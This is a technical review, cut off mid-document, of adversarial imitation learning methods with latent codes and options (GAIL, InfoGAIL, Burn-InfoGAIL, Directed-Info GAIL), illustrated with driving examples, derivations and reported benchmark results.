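# Adversarial imitation learning with latent options that switch within a trajectory

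## Background: imitating a demonstrator whose behaviour changes

Imitation learning trains a controller from recordings of someone performing a task, so that nobody has to write the control rules or a scoring function by hand. Each recording, or demonstration, is a sequence of states (what the sensors measure) and actions (what the demonstrator does). The trained controller, called a policy, maps a state to an action or to a probability for each action. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues count a self-driving vehicle from 1988 among the first successes in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018). The vehicle's network had a single hidden layer of five units and turned camera images into steering commands.

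A recording of one driver on a motorway might show the driver following a slower car, pulling out, passing it and returning to the lane. These are distinct ways of behaving, or modes, and the recording doesn't mark where one ends and the next begins. In this example, the state contains the driver's speed, the position in the lane and the gap to the car ahead. For 90 time steps, the gap stays near twenty metres and the driver keeps to the lane. For the next ten, the driver holds the wheel turned five degrees, though the speed and gap are the same as before and the car has not yet visibly moved sideways.

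A policy whose only input is the current state gives the same output at all hundred steps. If it outputs probabilities, it holds the lane with probability 0.9 and steers out with probability 0.1, sampled independently at each step, so its attempts to pull out last 1.1 steps on average, compared with ten for the driver. If it outputs a single angle, the best least-squares fit is half a degree, which produces a slow drift that the driver never showed. More generally, Osa and colleagues describe how fitting a simple distribution to two-peaked data by maximum likelihood places it between the peaks, while minimising the reverse KL divergence fits one peak and ignores the other.

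How much the behaviours blur together depends on what the state contains. Including the traffic in the next lane removes much of the ambiguity. Some remains because a driver's decision to overtake persists from one moment to the next, and no sensor measures it.

### Copying actions, inferring rewards

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, a distribution over starting states, a reward for each state-action pair, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the past only through the current state and action. This assumption applies to the road and the cars but not to the driver, who may well act on something older than the current state.

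In reinforcement learning the learner receives a reward and improves by trial and error, whereas in imitation learning it has demonstrations instead of a reward. Behaviour cloning, the simplest method, fits the policy to the recorded state-action pairs by supervised learning. It typically minimises the average of −log π(a|s) over the recording, where π(a|s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in state s. It needs no simulator and no further driving.

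When the cloned policy drives, a small steering error can put the car slightly to the left of anywhere the driver went. The recording contains no example of what to do there, so the next error is likely to be larger. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) attribute this compounding error to covariate shift, the mismatch between the states in the training data and the states the learner meets. They argue that cloning tends to need large amounts of data because of this compounding error.

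If a cloned policy slips with probability 0.001 at each step and never recovers, it spends on average about 5 steps off course in a 100-step task and about 19 in a 200-step task. Doubling the task's length therefore nearly quadruples the number of steps off course. This rough estimate is pessimistic, since real policies recover from some of their slips, but the problem is worst for long recordings that contain several behaviours.

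Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) goes after the reward instead. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, put the difference as one between asking "how" an expert acts and asking "why". An IRL method searches for a reward function under which the demonstrator's behaviour is optimal, then trains a policy on it. The search has too many answers: as Arulkumaran and Lillrank (2021), in *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning*, point out, every policy is optimal under a reward of zero everywhere. A common remedy, maximum causal entropy IRL, prefers policies that are as random as the data allow. With a cost c (a reward with its sign reversed), H(π) for the randomness of the policy and π_E for the demonstrator's policy, the problem is:

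max over c of { min over π of ( E_π[c(s,a)] − H(π) ) − E_πE[c(s,a)] }

The inner minimum is the lowest expected cost any policy can achieve under the cost function c, after subtracting a term that grows with the policy's randomness. The outer maximum selects the c for which the demonstrator's expected cost is furthest below that minimum. Each candidate c therefore needs its own reinforcement learning run, which is why the classic algorithms are slow.

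### The occupancy measure

Ho and Ermon found a way around the inner loop by describing a policy through the places it visits. The occupancy measure of a policy is:

ρ_π(s,a) = π(a|s) · Σ_t γ^t P(s_t = s | π)

The occupancy measure ρ_π(s,a) is how often, discounted over time, the policy π visits state s and takes action a there. The policy's expected cost is then Σ ρ_π(s,a) c(s,a), summed over all state-action pairs. Dividing ρ_π(s,a) by its total over all actions in state s recovers π(a|s), and no other policy that chooses actions based only on the current state has the same occupancy measure.

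The main theoretical result of "Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning" is that running IRL and then reinforcement learning on its output amounts to finding a policy whose occupancy measure is close to the demonstrator's. The penalty on the cost function determines how closeness is measured, and with no penalty the match is exact. Someone who only wants the policy therefore doesn't need to compute the reward first.

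The one-to-one link between policies and occupancy measures holds for policies that depend only on the current state, but the driver's policy depends on more than that. An occupancy measure records how often each action is taken in each state, but not the order of the actions, except where that order affects the state. The driver and the coin-tossing policy from the motorway example both spend 90% of their steps holding the lane and 10% steering out. If every step counts equally and the state stays the same throughout, their occupancy measures are identical, even though the driver overtakes and the coin-tossing policy only makes the car twitch.

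### Generative adversarial imitation learning

Exact matching is hopeless in a large environment, since a finite recording leaves most state-action pairs empty. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) replaces it with a contest between the policy and a discriminator D, a classifier that outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each pair. The objective is:

min over π, max over D of { E_π[log D(s,a)] + E_πE[log(1 − D(s,a))] − λH(π) }

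Here λ sets the weight of the randomness term. D is high on the learner's pairs and low on the demonstrator's, though many later papers, including Arulkumaran and Lillrank's, use the opposite convention. For a fixed policy, the best possible discriminator is ρ_π / (ρ_π + ρ_E), where ρ_E is the demonstrator's occupancy measure. With this discriminator, the first two terms equal, up to a constant, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures, a standard distance between distributions that is zero only when they are the same.

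One round of training runs as follows.

1. Roll out the current policy in the simulator and store the state-action pairs it produces.
2. Take a gradient step on the discriminator, so that its output rises on those pairs and falls on the demonstrator's.
3. Give each of the policy's pairs the reward −log D(s,a).
4. Update the policy by reinforcement learning towards a higher total reward. Ho and Ermon used trust region policy optimisation, which limits how far the policy can move in one update, because the estimates are noisy.

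If the policy visits a state-action pair three times as often as the driver did, the best discriminator outputs 0.75 there and the reward is 0.29. If the policy visits a pair a third as often as the driver, the output is 0.25 and the reward is 1.39. The policy therefore shifts towards pairs it has visited too rarely, and the next round starts from the new visit frequencies. Since the update uses the sum of rewards along a trajectory, an action also earns credit for later leading back to states the driver visited, which doesn't happen in cloning.

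Ho and Ermon tested this on nine simulated control tasks, with demonstrations of about 50 pairs each. On the hardest, a walking humanoid, GAIL matched the demonstrator at every dataset size, while cloning never exceeded 60% of the demonstrator's performance. On a simple reaching task, cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL. GAIL also needed a lot of simulation, about as much as training the demonstrator from the true reward.

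GAIL does not always outperform cloning. Arulkumaran and Lillrank reimplemented a range of methods in 2021, with equal tuning budgets, and tested them on four simulated robots. Cloning scored 1,006 to GAIL's 13 on the one-legged hopper and 509 to −863 on the running cheetah. GAIL scored higher only on the two-legged walker, by 281 to 220. They recommend trying non-adversarial methods first. However, their GAIL used a modified reward formula. Their reinforcement learning algorithm also reached only about half the demonstrations' score on the walker, even with the true reward, so some of GAIL's weakness may come from the fourth step of the loop rather than the discriminator.

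### Why the discriminator is not a reusable reward

GAIL's discriminator supplies a reward throughout training, but that reward does not work afterwards as a description of what the driver wanted. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) explain why in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Once the policy matches the demonstrator, the best discriminator outputs 0.5 for every state and action, so the reward is the same everywhere and ranks no behaviour above any other. *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* (2022) concludes that a converged discriminator cannot train a new policy from scratch.

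Stopping training early does not help much, because the discriminator is then comparing the demonstrator with an unfinished policy, and its output changes as that policy changes. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) adds that the demonstrator's own trajectories may not be optimal under the discriminator's reward. The reward's sign also matters, since a reward that is always positive, such as −log D, favours long episodes whatever happens in them, and one that is always negative favours ending episodes early.

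GAIL's policy also transfers poorly when the demonstrator's body changes. Fu and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged "ant" to run, then shrank and disabled two of its legs. GAIL's policy, which was close to optimal on the intact ant, scored −58.8 on the damaged one and did not move it forward. Their method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), structures the discriminator so that one can extract a reward from it. Retrained on a version of this reward that depends only on the state, the damaged ant scored 130.3, compared with 315.5 when retrained on the true reward.

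No method can fully determine a demonstrator's reward from optimal demonstrations in a single environment. Adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, where γ is the discount factor, Φ is any function of the state and s′ is the next state, does not change the optimal policy. The demonstrations therefore fit both rewards equally well, but the optimal actions under the two rewards can differ once the environment changes.

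### Codes, options and the rule for switching

The motorway policy had no input for what the driver was in the middle of doing. A latent code provides one. It is an unobserved discrete variable c that the policy receives along with the state, so π(a|s,c) can hold the lane under one value and steer out under another. Li, Song and Ermon (2017) observe in *InfoGAIL* that GAIL gives the policy no reason to use the code, so they add a mutual-information term that rewards behaviour from which the code can be guessed. Adding a code also doesn't specify when its value should change.

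Options can describe how a demonstrator switches between behaviours. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) introduced them to reinforcement learning as a way of planning with actions that last longer than one step. In the notation of *Adversarial Option-Aware Hierarchical Imitation Learning* (Jing, Huang et al., 2021), an option o has a set of states in which it may start, a sub-policy π_o(a|s) that chooses actions while the option runs, and a termination function β_o(s) that gives the probability of stopping in state s. When an option stops, a separate rule π_O(o|s) picks the next one.

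Learning starting sets and stopping rules separately is awkward, so Jing and colleagues fold them into two policies. They assume that every option may start in any state and that a stop always leads to a different option. The high-level policy, which chooses the current option o from the state and the previous option o′, is then:

π_H(o|s,o′) = β_o′(s) π_O(o|s) + (1 − β_o′(s)) · 1{o = o′}

The last factor is 1 if the option stays the same and 0 otherwise. The high-level policy stops the current option with probability β and chooses again; otherwise it continues with the same option. The low-level policy π_L(a|s,o) is the sub-policy of the current option. *Option-Aware Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Control* (2022) builds its high-level policy from the termination rule in the same way.

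In the motorway example, the "follow" option might stop with probability 0.02 per step in dense traffic, so it would last 50 steps on average. When the next lane clears, that probability might rise to 0.5. The "overtake" option then takes over within a step or two and stays active until the slower car is behind. The twitching disappears because the same option persists across steps, even though the action can change at each step.

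Options make a policy more expressive but harder to identify from demonstrations. Several pairs of high-level and low-level policies can produce the same state-action occupancy measure, so a hierarchical policy that matches the driver's actions perfectly may still divide the driving among its options differently than the driver does. Jing and colleagues therefore match an occupancy measure that also includes the current and previous options. The recording does not contain the driver's options, so the algorithm has to infer one for every step, which segments the demonstration.

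### Three sources of variation

Recorded drives differ for several reasons, and a method built for one reason can mishandle another. Some demonstrators are cautious, while others leave small gaps. A single person also varies between trips. Li and colleagues note that the same individual may decide differently in the same situation, passing on the left today and on the right tomorrow. Both kinds of variation suit a method like InfoGAIL, which draws a latent code at the start of each drive and keeps it fixed.

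A code that stays fixed for a whole trajectory does not suit behaviour that varies within it. *Directed-Info GAIL* (Sharma, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) uses the example of a driver who keeps to a lane, changes lanes, turns and brakes, in different orders and for different lengths of time. A fixed code would have to cover that entire sequence with a single value, so the blur from the opening example would return within the drive. *Directed-Info GAIL* therefore lets the code change during the drive.

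The opposite mistake is also possible. A switching model trained on recordings from a cautious and an aggressive driver may learn one option for each person. Nothing in the option framework then prevents the learned policy from switching between the two drivers' styles partway through a trajectory. Real driving datasets contain variation between manoeuvres, habits and people all at once, so a discovered code may stand for any of the three.

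### A change of behaviour and a change of reward

A demonstrator's actions can change while the aim stays the same. A driver who wants to arrive soon and avoid a collision will follow the car ahead while the next lane is full and overtake when it clears, and one reward function covers both. Fu and colleagues built a small maze that isolates this case. The goal and the reward stay the same, but a wall moves between training and testing, so the agent must go round on the right instead of the left. GAIL's policy keeps to the old path, which the wall now blocks. In contrast, when a driver turns round to fetch a forgotten passport, the aim has changed because the destination is different.

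Some methods assign rewards to the segments directly. According to Sharma and colleagues, a 2015 method by Ranchod and colleagues first cuts demonstrations into segments and then infers a reward for each. *OptionGAN* (2017) learns options that each have a reward as well as a policy. This report uses "reward-switching IRL" as a general name for explaining one trajectory by several rewards and a rule for switching between them.

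A recording of a driver can always be explained by goals that switch, so finding such an explanation is weak evidence that they did. Fu and colleagues show that an unrestricted adversarial reward converges to log π_E(a|s), the logarithm of the demonstrator's own action probabilities. In the same way, one can use log π_L(a|s,o) as the reward for any option and claim that the driver's goals switch whenever the option does, and nothing in the recording can contradict this. To provide stronger evidence, a method has to restrict the form of the reward, for instance to functions of the state, or test its rewards under conditions that the recording does not contain. If the overtaking lane is closed, for example, a reward for arriving soon may lead the car to take the next exit, while a reward that copies the "overtake" option still favours steering into the closed lane.

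## InfoGAIL: one latent code for each drive

Suppose half of the recorded drives pass a slower car on the left and half on the right. A policy could use a latent code with two values to choose the side, but plain GAIL gives it no reason to. The discriminator never receives the code, so a policy that picks a side at random regardless of the code earns the same reward as one that assigns a side to each code value. Training can also settle on a policy that always passes on the right, even though it matches the recordings less well.

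### The mutual-information bound

The remedy comes from image generation. Chen, Duan and colleagues (2016), in *InfoGAN*, observed that an image generator can ignore its code by producing the same distribution of images under every value. They added a term for the mutual information between the code and the output, which Li and colleagues carried over to trajectories:

I(c;τ) = H(c) − H(c|τ)

Here τ is a trajectory produced by the policy. H(c) measures the uncertainty about the code, and H(c|τ) measures the uncertainty that remains once the trajectory is known. The mutual information is zero if behaviour doesn't depend on the code, and it equals H(c) if every trajectory uniquely identifies the code. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and two equally likely codes have H(c) = ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

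Computing H(c|τ) exactly requires the true posterior P(c|τ), the probability of each code given the trajectory, which is hard to obtain. Chen and colleagues replace it with a trained network Q, the code posterior. The derivation takes two lines:

I(c;τ) = H(c) + E[log Q(c|τ)] + E[KL(P(·|τ) ‖ Q(·|τ))]

I(c;τ) ≥ H(c) + E[log Q(c|τ)] = L_I(π,Q)

The KL divergence is never negative, so dropping it leaves a lower bound. The bound becomes exact when Q equals the true posterior.

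With two equally likely codes, suppose Q identifies the right one in 80% of drives. If Q is calibrated, it assigns the predicted code a probability of 0.8 each time, and the bound is 0.69 + 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or about 0.19 nats. This is little more than a quarter of the 0.69 nats available. For a calibrated Q, the bound rises to 0.37 at 90% accuracy and 0.64 at 99%. If Q is overconfident and assigns the predicted code a probability of 0.99 but is still right only 80% of the time, the bound is −0.24. A low value can therefore mean that the codes produce similar drives or that Q is poor.

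Trained on handwritten digits with ten equally likely codes, InfoGAN quickly learned to generate images that carried the maximum 2.30 nats of information about the code, while an ordinary generator's images carried little. The codes also corresponded to the digits. After Chen and colleagues matched each code to a digit, the codes classified images with a 5% error rate.

The bound does not guarantee that kind of match, because it depends only on what the policy produces. A policy that drives slightly left of the lane's centre under one code and slightly right under the other can reach the full 0.69 nats. Only the discriminator ties the policy to the recordings, and any division of the demonstrated behaviour can satisfy it, whether by side, by speed or by some unintended feature.

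### The objective and the training loop

Li and colleagues treat the demonstrator as a mixture of several policies, one of which a code selects for the whole trajectory. InfoGAIL's objective is GAIL's with the bound added:

min over π and Q, max over D of { E_π[log D(s,a)] + E_πE[log(1 − D(s,a))] − λ₁L_I(π,Q) − λ₂H(π) }

The weight λ₁ sets how much a recognisable code counts. One round of training runs as follows.

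1. Draw a code from the prior p(c) for each rollout and keep it fixed until the rollout ends.
2. Update the discriminator on equal numbers of pairs from the rollouts and the demonstrations, as in GAIL.
3. Train Q to predict, from the policy's own pairs, the code drawn in step 1.
4. Update the policy by trust region policy optimisation with the reward −log D(s,a) + λ₁ log Q(c|s,a).

Step 3 needs no human labels because the algorithm drew the codes itself. However, the user must specify the number of codes, as Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis note. The prior must also be known in advance, and a uniform prior causes problems when some modes are rarer than others, which the section on imbalanced demonstrations covers.

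The bound uses Q(c|τ), but the algorithm uses Q(c|s,a). Li and colleagues made this simplification because processing whole trajectories of camera images would take too much computation. The result is still a lower bound, since a single state-action pair cannot carry more information about the code than the trajectory that contains it. However, the simplification rewards the policy for revealing the code at every step. While a driver follows the slower car, a pass on the left and a pass on the right look the same, so a calibrated Q outputs 0.5 and log Q is −0.69. The policy can raise log Q towards 0 at every step by drifting to one side early, and only the discriminator's reward discourages this.

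In training, InfoGAIL keeps the code fixed within each rollout, so it separates whole trajectories and learns no rule for switching. Running Q along a recording therefore gives repeated guesses at a single constant, one for each step, even though the result can look like a segmentation. Sharma and colleagues set out to address the lack of a switching rule.

Only the policy receives the code as input. *Situated GAIL* (2019) points out that the discriminator therefore cannot give each mode its own reward, so InfoGAIL can represent several policies but only one reward function.

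### Circles, turns and overtaking

Li and colleagues first tested InfoGAIL on a point moving at constant speed in a plane. The state was the point's last five positions, and the action was a direction. The unlabelled demonstrations traced three different circle-like paths. Behavioural cloning, GAIL and InfoGAIL all used the same network with a three-valued latent code, but only InfoGAIL had the mutual-information term. Cloning drifted off the paths. GAIL produced circles but did not separate the three kinds of path, while InfoGAIL produced a different kind for each code value. Li and colleagues show these results in a plot of the trajectories and do not report a score.

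*Diverse Imitation Learning via Self-Organizing Generative Models* (Vahabpour, Wang and colleagues, 2022) later reran the experiment and scored each step from 0 to 1 for closeness to the right circle, after choosing the most favourable match between codes and circles. Over 1,000 steps, the demonstrator scored 998 and InfoGAIL scored 766. The paper's own cloning method, which tries every code on a demonstration and keeps the one that best reproduces the actions, scored 992.

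InfoGAIL did far worse on simulated robots. With a four-legged robot that walked in six directions, it scored −14.5 against the demonstrator's 1,032, and with a humanoid it scored 1,334 against 6,207. These scores come from Vahabpour and colleagues, who were testing a rival method but tried a range of weights for InfoGAIL's mutual-information term. Part of the failure may come from pretraining. They pretrained every policy by cloning, and they gave InfoGAIL random codes because it has no way to assign codes to demonstrations beforehand. Cloning with random codes teaches a policy to ignore the code, which the mutual-information term must then undo. Li and colleagues also started from cloning, so their own policies may have faced the same problem.

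The driving tests used TORCS, a racing simulator. Li and colleagues recorded one set of demonstrations for turning, on either the inside or the outside lane, and another for passing, on either the left or the right. Each set had 80 trajectories of 100 frames, and the code had two equally likely values. The state combined a camera image with ten numbers for the car's velocity, its damage and its last two actions, so even a single state-action pair contained a little history. The discriminator was a Wasserstein critic, which outputs an unbounded score instead of a probability and tends to train more stably.

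Early in training, the two codes produced similar driving, with frequent collisions. By the end, their paths were clearly distinct, with a few exceptions. On the turn, an even mix of the two codes, which was not used in training, produced a path between the two lanes.

To check whether the codes matched the demonstrator's modes, Li and colleagues ran Q on the recorded pairs and compared its output with the side that the driver had actually taken. The results for overtaking were:

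| Method | Pairs classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Chance | 50% |
| K-means clustering | 55.4% |
| Principal component analysis | 61.7% |
| InfoGAIL | 81.9% |
| Support vector machine, trained with labels | 85.8% |
| Convolutional network, trained with labels | 90.8% |

On the turn, Q classified almost every pair correctly. This is much better evidence than a high mutual-information bound, because Q learned only from the policy's pairs and was tested on the demonstrator's. If the codes had stood for a difference found only in the policy's behaviour, Q would have done little better than chance. The 81.9% is also closer to the best achievable accuracy than it looks, since some frames may not show which side the driver will take and even the supervised network misclassified 9.2% of them. However, the test was favourable, because Li and colleagues had selected recordings with two prominent modes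 and then supplied two codes.

InfoGAIL's best-known driving result is unrelated to modes, because it comes from a separate experiment that used no latent code. A person drove 20 trajectories of 500 frames as fast as possible without crashing. The full system travelled 1,227 units on average before a collision, compared with 1,204 for the person, 914 for GAIL and 702 for behavior cloning. The gains came from the Wasserstein critic, a buffer of past rollouts and an extra reward for driving fast.

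### The agent that swerved

Li and colleagues also trained a plain GAIL agent on the overtaking recordings. It passed the other car on the right and then swerved left, combining the start of one demonstrated manoeuvre with the end of the other.

They attribute this to the discriminator, which scores state-action pairs one at a time. An agent that always passes on the right visits the left-hand pairs too rarely, so the discriminator gives those pairs a high reward. The agent can collect some of that reward by swinging left after the pass. If the swing takes five frames out of a hundred, the other 95 can each look like something in the recordings. A discriminator that scored whole trajectories could penalise the combination of passing on the right and then swinging left.

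Scoring single pairs is probably only part of the explanation. Once the car is alongside, its position shows which side it took, so a policy that chose a side at random while still behind the other car and then stayed there would match both the recorded pairs and the recorded trajectories. But the policies in these tests were Gaussian with a fixed spread, so plain GAIL could not represent an even split between steering left and steering right at any one state. The evidence is also thin, since Li and colleagues plot the agent's paths without measuring how often it swerved.

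A latent code lets the Gaussian policy steer left for one value and right for the other. Once the rollouts cover both sides, the policy no longer gains by swerving. However, InfoGAIL's discriminator and posterior still evaluate one state-action pair at a time. Two codes that swerved in opposite directions would still be easy to tell apart, because one would be on the right while alongside and the other on the left. Only the few frames of the swerve would incur a penalty, so a recognisable code does not ensure that the whole trajectory makes sense.

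### An intention that researchers changed by hand

Hausman, Chebotar and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Modal Imitation Learning from Unstructured Demonstrations using Generative Adversarial Nets*, developed a very similar method at the same time. They call the code a latent intention, i, and start from a different requirement, that the policy's actions should be varied when the intention is unknown and predictable when it is known. They therefore maximise H(π(a|s)) − H(π(a|s,i)), which is the mutual information between the intention and the action in a given state, provided that the state carries no information about the intention. The resulting reward term, λ_I log p(i|s,a), is InfoGAIL's term in other notation. *Behavioral Mode Discovery for Fine-tuning Multimodal Generative Policies* (2026) justifies the same difference in entropies, under the same assumption, as a measure of whether a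 policy is multimodal.

The paper is inconsistent about whether the intention can change during a rollout. Its equations give each time step its own intention and multiply in that intention's probability, which describes a new draw at every step. A driver who redrew at every step would twitch like the coin-tossing policy on the motorway. But the experiments mostly report one behaviour for each value of the intention, and *Burn-In Demonstrations for Multi-Modal Imitation Learning* (Kuefler and Kochenderfer, 2017) describes the method as drawing its code at the start of each trial.

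In one experiment, a simulated arm had to grasp a block and push it to a goal, and Hausman and colleagues switched the intention by hand once the arm held the block. The policy then moved from grasping to pushing, so it does respond to a change of intention mid-rollout. But the method didn't learn when to switch, and they left a policy over intentions to future work. The method also didn't have to find the boundary between grasping and pushing in a continuous recording, because they supplied the two as separate demonstrations. Training used shuffled pairs, which removed all information about order.

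In their other experiments, removing the information term left the policy with only one behaviour. With a two-legged walker and mixed demonstrations of running forwards, running backwards and jumping, the full method learned all three at close to the experts' level, but without the term every intention produced jumping. A humanoid trained with the term ran forwards and balanced almost as well as the experts but was worse at running backwards. Without the term, it only balanced. Hausman and colleagues recommend monitoring the intention predictor's error, because a high or rising error indicates that the policy has collapsed to one behaviour.

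A continuous intention avoids choosing the number of modes. On a reaching task, it found both targets when there were two, but only two targets when there were four. The discrete version, with as many values as targets, reached all four.

A reaching task with a single target gave the clearest evidence that different codes need not correspond to different modes in the expert's behavior. The expert reached the target in one consistent way, but the researchers gave the method two intentions. After they thinned out the expert's data to leave more room for variation, the information term led the policy to take a different path to the target for each intention.

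The method did poorly in a recent test, though it wasn't designed for the test's conditions. In *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments*, Islam (2026) adapted it to learn from recordings alone, without a simulator, and used it to predict how students would choose to work on problems in a probability tutor. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.627, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A method that divides each trajectory and lets the reward evolve scored 0.879. Islam groups Hausman and colleagues' method with models of changing rewards, but a method with one fixed reward scored 0.801 in the same test. The low score is therefore better evidence about the offline adaptation than about the value of switching.

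### Burn-InfoGAIL: inferring the code from earlier driving

Traffic simulators often replay a recorded driver and then hand control of the car to a learned policy. If the recorded driver was cautious and InfoGAIL samples the aggressive code, the car's driving style changes at the handover. Kuefler and Kochenderfer's Burn-InfoGAIL avoids this by inferring the code from the recorded stretch, which they call the burn-in demonstration. Q predicts a code for each state-action pair in the stretch, and the policy uses the most frequent prediction from then on.

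In InfoGAIL the fixed prior ensures that every code gets used. Burn-InfoGAIL removes this safeguard because Q chooses the code at the start of the rollout and is then scored on predicting that code from the policy's driving. Q can score perfectly by always choosing the same code. It did so when Kuefler and Kochenderfer trained without any safeguard, reaching 100% accuracy with codes that had no relation to the drivers' styles. They therefore added a reward for using all codes equally often on average. With a weight of 500 on this term, accuracy and agreement with the true styles both rose during training.

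The tests took place on a simulated oval track with four kinds of rule-based driver:

- aggressive drivers, with high speed, strong acceleration and short gaps;
- passive drivers, with low speed, gentle acceleration and long gaps;
- speeders, with high speed and strong acceleration but long gaps;
- tailgaters, with low speed and gentle acceleration but short gaps.

Kuefler and Kochenderfer used 960 demonstrations for training and 480 for validation, each five seconds long. They compared the inferred codes with the true styles by adjusted mutual information, which is about 0 for random groupings and 1 for identical ones. Burn-InfoGAIL scored 0.38, InfoGAIL 0.16 and k-means 0. A variational autoencoder (a network that compresses each demonstration into a few numbers) followed by k-means scored 0.24. A support vector machine trained with the true labels scored 0.95, so five seconds of driving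 were enough to identify the style almost perfectly. Burn-InfoGAIL reached 40% of that score.

The inferred code still improved the driving. Over 30-second rollouts from 1,000 starting points, Burn-InfoGAIL stayed closest to the original driver's speed and position for the longest time. Plain GAIL preserved differences in style for about ten seconds, probably because the car's initial speed already reflects its driver, and then drifted towards average driving. Errors such as leaving the road were more mixed:

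| Share of time steps | Off the road | In collision | Reversing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn-InfoGAIL | 7.4% | 6.1% | 0% |
| InfoGAIL | 3.3% | 9.9% | 12.6% |
| GAIL | 16.5% | 5.9% | 17.7% |
| Variational autoencoder | 75.6% | 2.1% | 0% |

The autoencoder kept the right speed but left the road at bends, because it trained without a simulator and so never learned to recover from its own errors.

In *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Bhattacharyya, Wulfe and colleagues (2020) present Burn-InfoGAIL alongside other extensions of GAIL that they tested on recordings from a Los Angeles highway. Their style experiment used simulated drivers on the oval track, so its results are not evidence about people. Each driver was a program with one of four settings, which never changed during a drive. This suits a method that takes a majority vote. If a burn-in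 contained three seconds of following and two of pulling out, the vote would return the code for following, and the policy would keep it for the rest of the drive.

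## Directed-Info GAIL: a latent code that can change at every step

A majority vote over five seconds of driving loses the moment when the driver switched from following to pulling out. Sharma and colleagues' Directed-Info GAIL can capture that switch because it gives every time step its own latent code. Each demonstration τ has an unobserved sequence of codes c = (c_1, c_2, …). As in the option model, a high-level policy chooses each new code and a low-level policy chooses the action.

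### Why mutual information needs the future

The obvious first attempt is to keep InfoGAIL's mutual-information term and put the sequence of codes in place of the single code. The uncertainty H(c|τ) then splits into one term per step, and the lower bound becomes:

I(c;τ) ≥ H(c) + Σ_t E[log q(c_t | c_1:t−1, τ)]

The posterior q estimates the code at step t from the earlier codes and the whole trajectory, including the steps after t. This works in InfoGAIL because the posterior only scores the policy during training, and the user picks the code at the start of each drive. A changing code needs a rule that picks the next value during the drive, and Sharma and colleagues want to use the posterior for this. On a recording, q can label frame 90 as the start of an overtake because frames 91 to 120 show the car changing lanes, but during a drive those later frames aren't available when the code for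 frame 90 has to be picked.

Using future steps to infer the code is harmless when the only aim is to label recordings, but it causes trouble when a policy trains on those labels. *Hierarchical Imitation Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2023) describes agents that rely on the inferred code for information about external events that they should take from their latest observation. Suppose the code for a recorded drive reflects that a traffic light was about to turn green. The policy can learn to set off when the code has that value, whatever the light shows. It can then drive through a red light when the code comes from somewhere other than a recording.

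### Directed information and its bound

Directed information measures how much one sequence tells about another when both unfold in time. Tsur, Sabag and colleagues (2026), in *Directed Information*, trace the idea to Hans Marko's work in the 1960s and its present definition to James Massey in 1990. From a trajectory to its codes, it is:

I(τ→c) = Σ_t I(τ_1:t ; c_t | c_1:t−1) = H(c) − Σ_t H(c_t | c_1:t−1, τ_1:t)

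Each term conditions on the trajectory only up to step t. In Sharma and colleagues' notation, τ_1:t includes the state s_t but not the action a_t, which the new code is about to influence. Extra information never increases uncertainty on average, so leaving out the future can't make the last sum smaller. Directed information is therefore never greater than mutual information.

A driver who is following a slower car might pull out with probability 0.1 at each step. Given only the past codes, the uncertainty about the next code is −0.1 ln 0.1 − 0.9 ln 0.9, or about 0.33 nats. The complete recording removes this uncertainty because later frames show whether the car changed lanes, so mutual information includes the full 0.33 nats. Directed information is also 0.33 nats if the driver pulls out exactly when the next lane clears and the state includes that lane, but it is zero if the driver pulls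 out on a whim. Tsur and colleagues give a similar example with two sequences of coin tosses, in which the first always reveals the next toss of the second. The sequences share a lot of information, but all of it flows from the first to the second.

Massey showed that mutual information is the sum of the two directed flows:

I(c;τ) = I(τ→c) + Σ_t I(c_1:t−1 ; (a_t−1, s_t) | τ_1:t−1)

The first part measures how well the drive so far predicts the next code, and the second measures how much the codes influence what happens next. Directed-Info GAIL maximises only the first part, so its information term favours codes that follow from the situation, whereas InfoGAIL's favours codes that visibly affect the behaviour. Because Directed-Info GAIL's term does not tie the codes to the actions, the method relies mostly on the autoencoder described below to do so.

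The lower bound follows in the same way as InfoGAIL's:

I(τ→c) = H(c) + Σ_t E[log p(c_t | c_1:t−1, τ_1:t)]

= H(c) + Σ_t E[log q(c_t | c_1:t−1, τ_1:t)] + Σ_t E[KL(p ‖ q)]

≥ H(c) + Σ_t E[log q(c_t | c_1:t−1, τ_1:t)] = L(π,q)

The second line replaces the true posterior p with the learned posterior q, and the third line drops the KL divergence between them. The learned posterior depends only on the past, so it can select codes while the car is moving.

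The sampling step is also weaker than the rest of the derivation. The expectation is over codes and trajectories that occur together, and sampling such pairs would require the true posterior. Sharma and colleagues instead draw the code sequence first and let the policy act on it, arguing that c_t cannot influence the earlier state s_t. But a code can be evidence about a state without influencing it. For example, if the driver only pulls out when the lane is clear, the code "overtake" shows that the lane was clear. Drawing the codes first removes this evidence. No posterior can then predict the next code better from the trajectory than from the earlier codes alone, so the estimate of L(π,q) never rises above zero and doesn't measure the directed information.

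The log q term still works as a reward. It is higher when the policy reaches a state where q gives the next code in the sequence a high probability. For instance, a policy acting under "overtake" earns more reward by passing the slower car before the sequence returns to "follow".

The full objective is InfoGAIL's with L(π,q) in place of the mutual-information bound, again weighted by λ₁. In practice, Sharma and colleagues leave out H(c). *Option-Aware Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Control* criticises this omission because the remaining bound is negative and trivial to satisfy. However, if the distribution of codes is fixed, H(c) is constant and does not affect the policy's updates.

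### An autoencoder first, then GAIL

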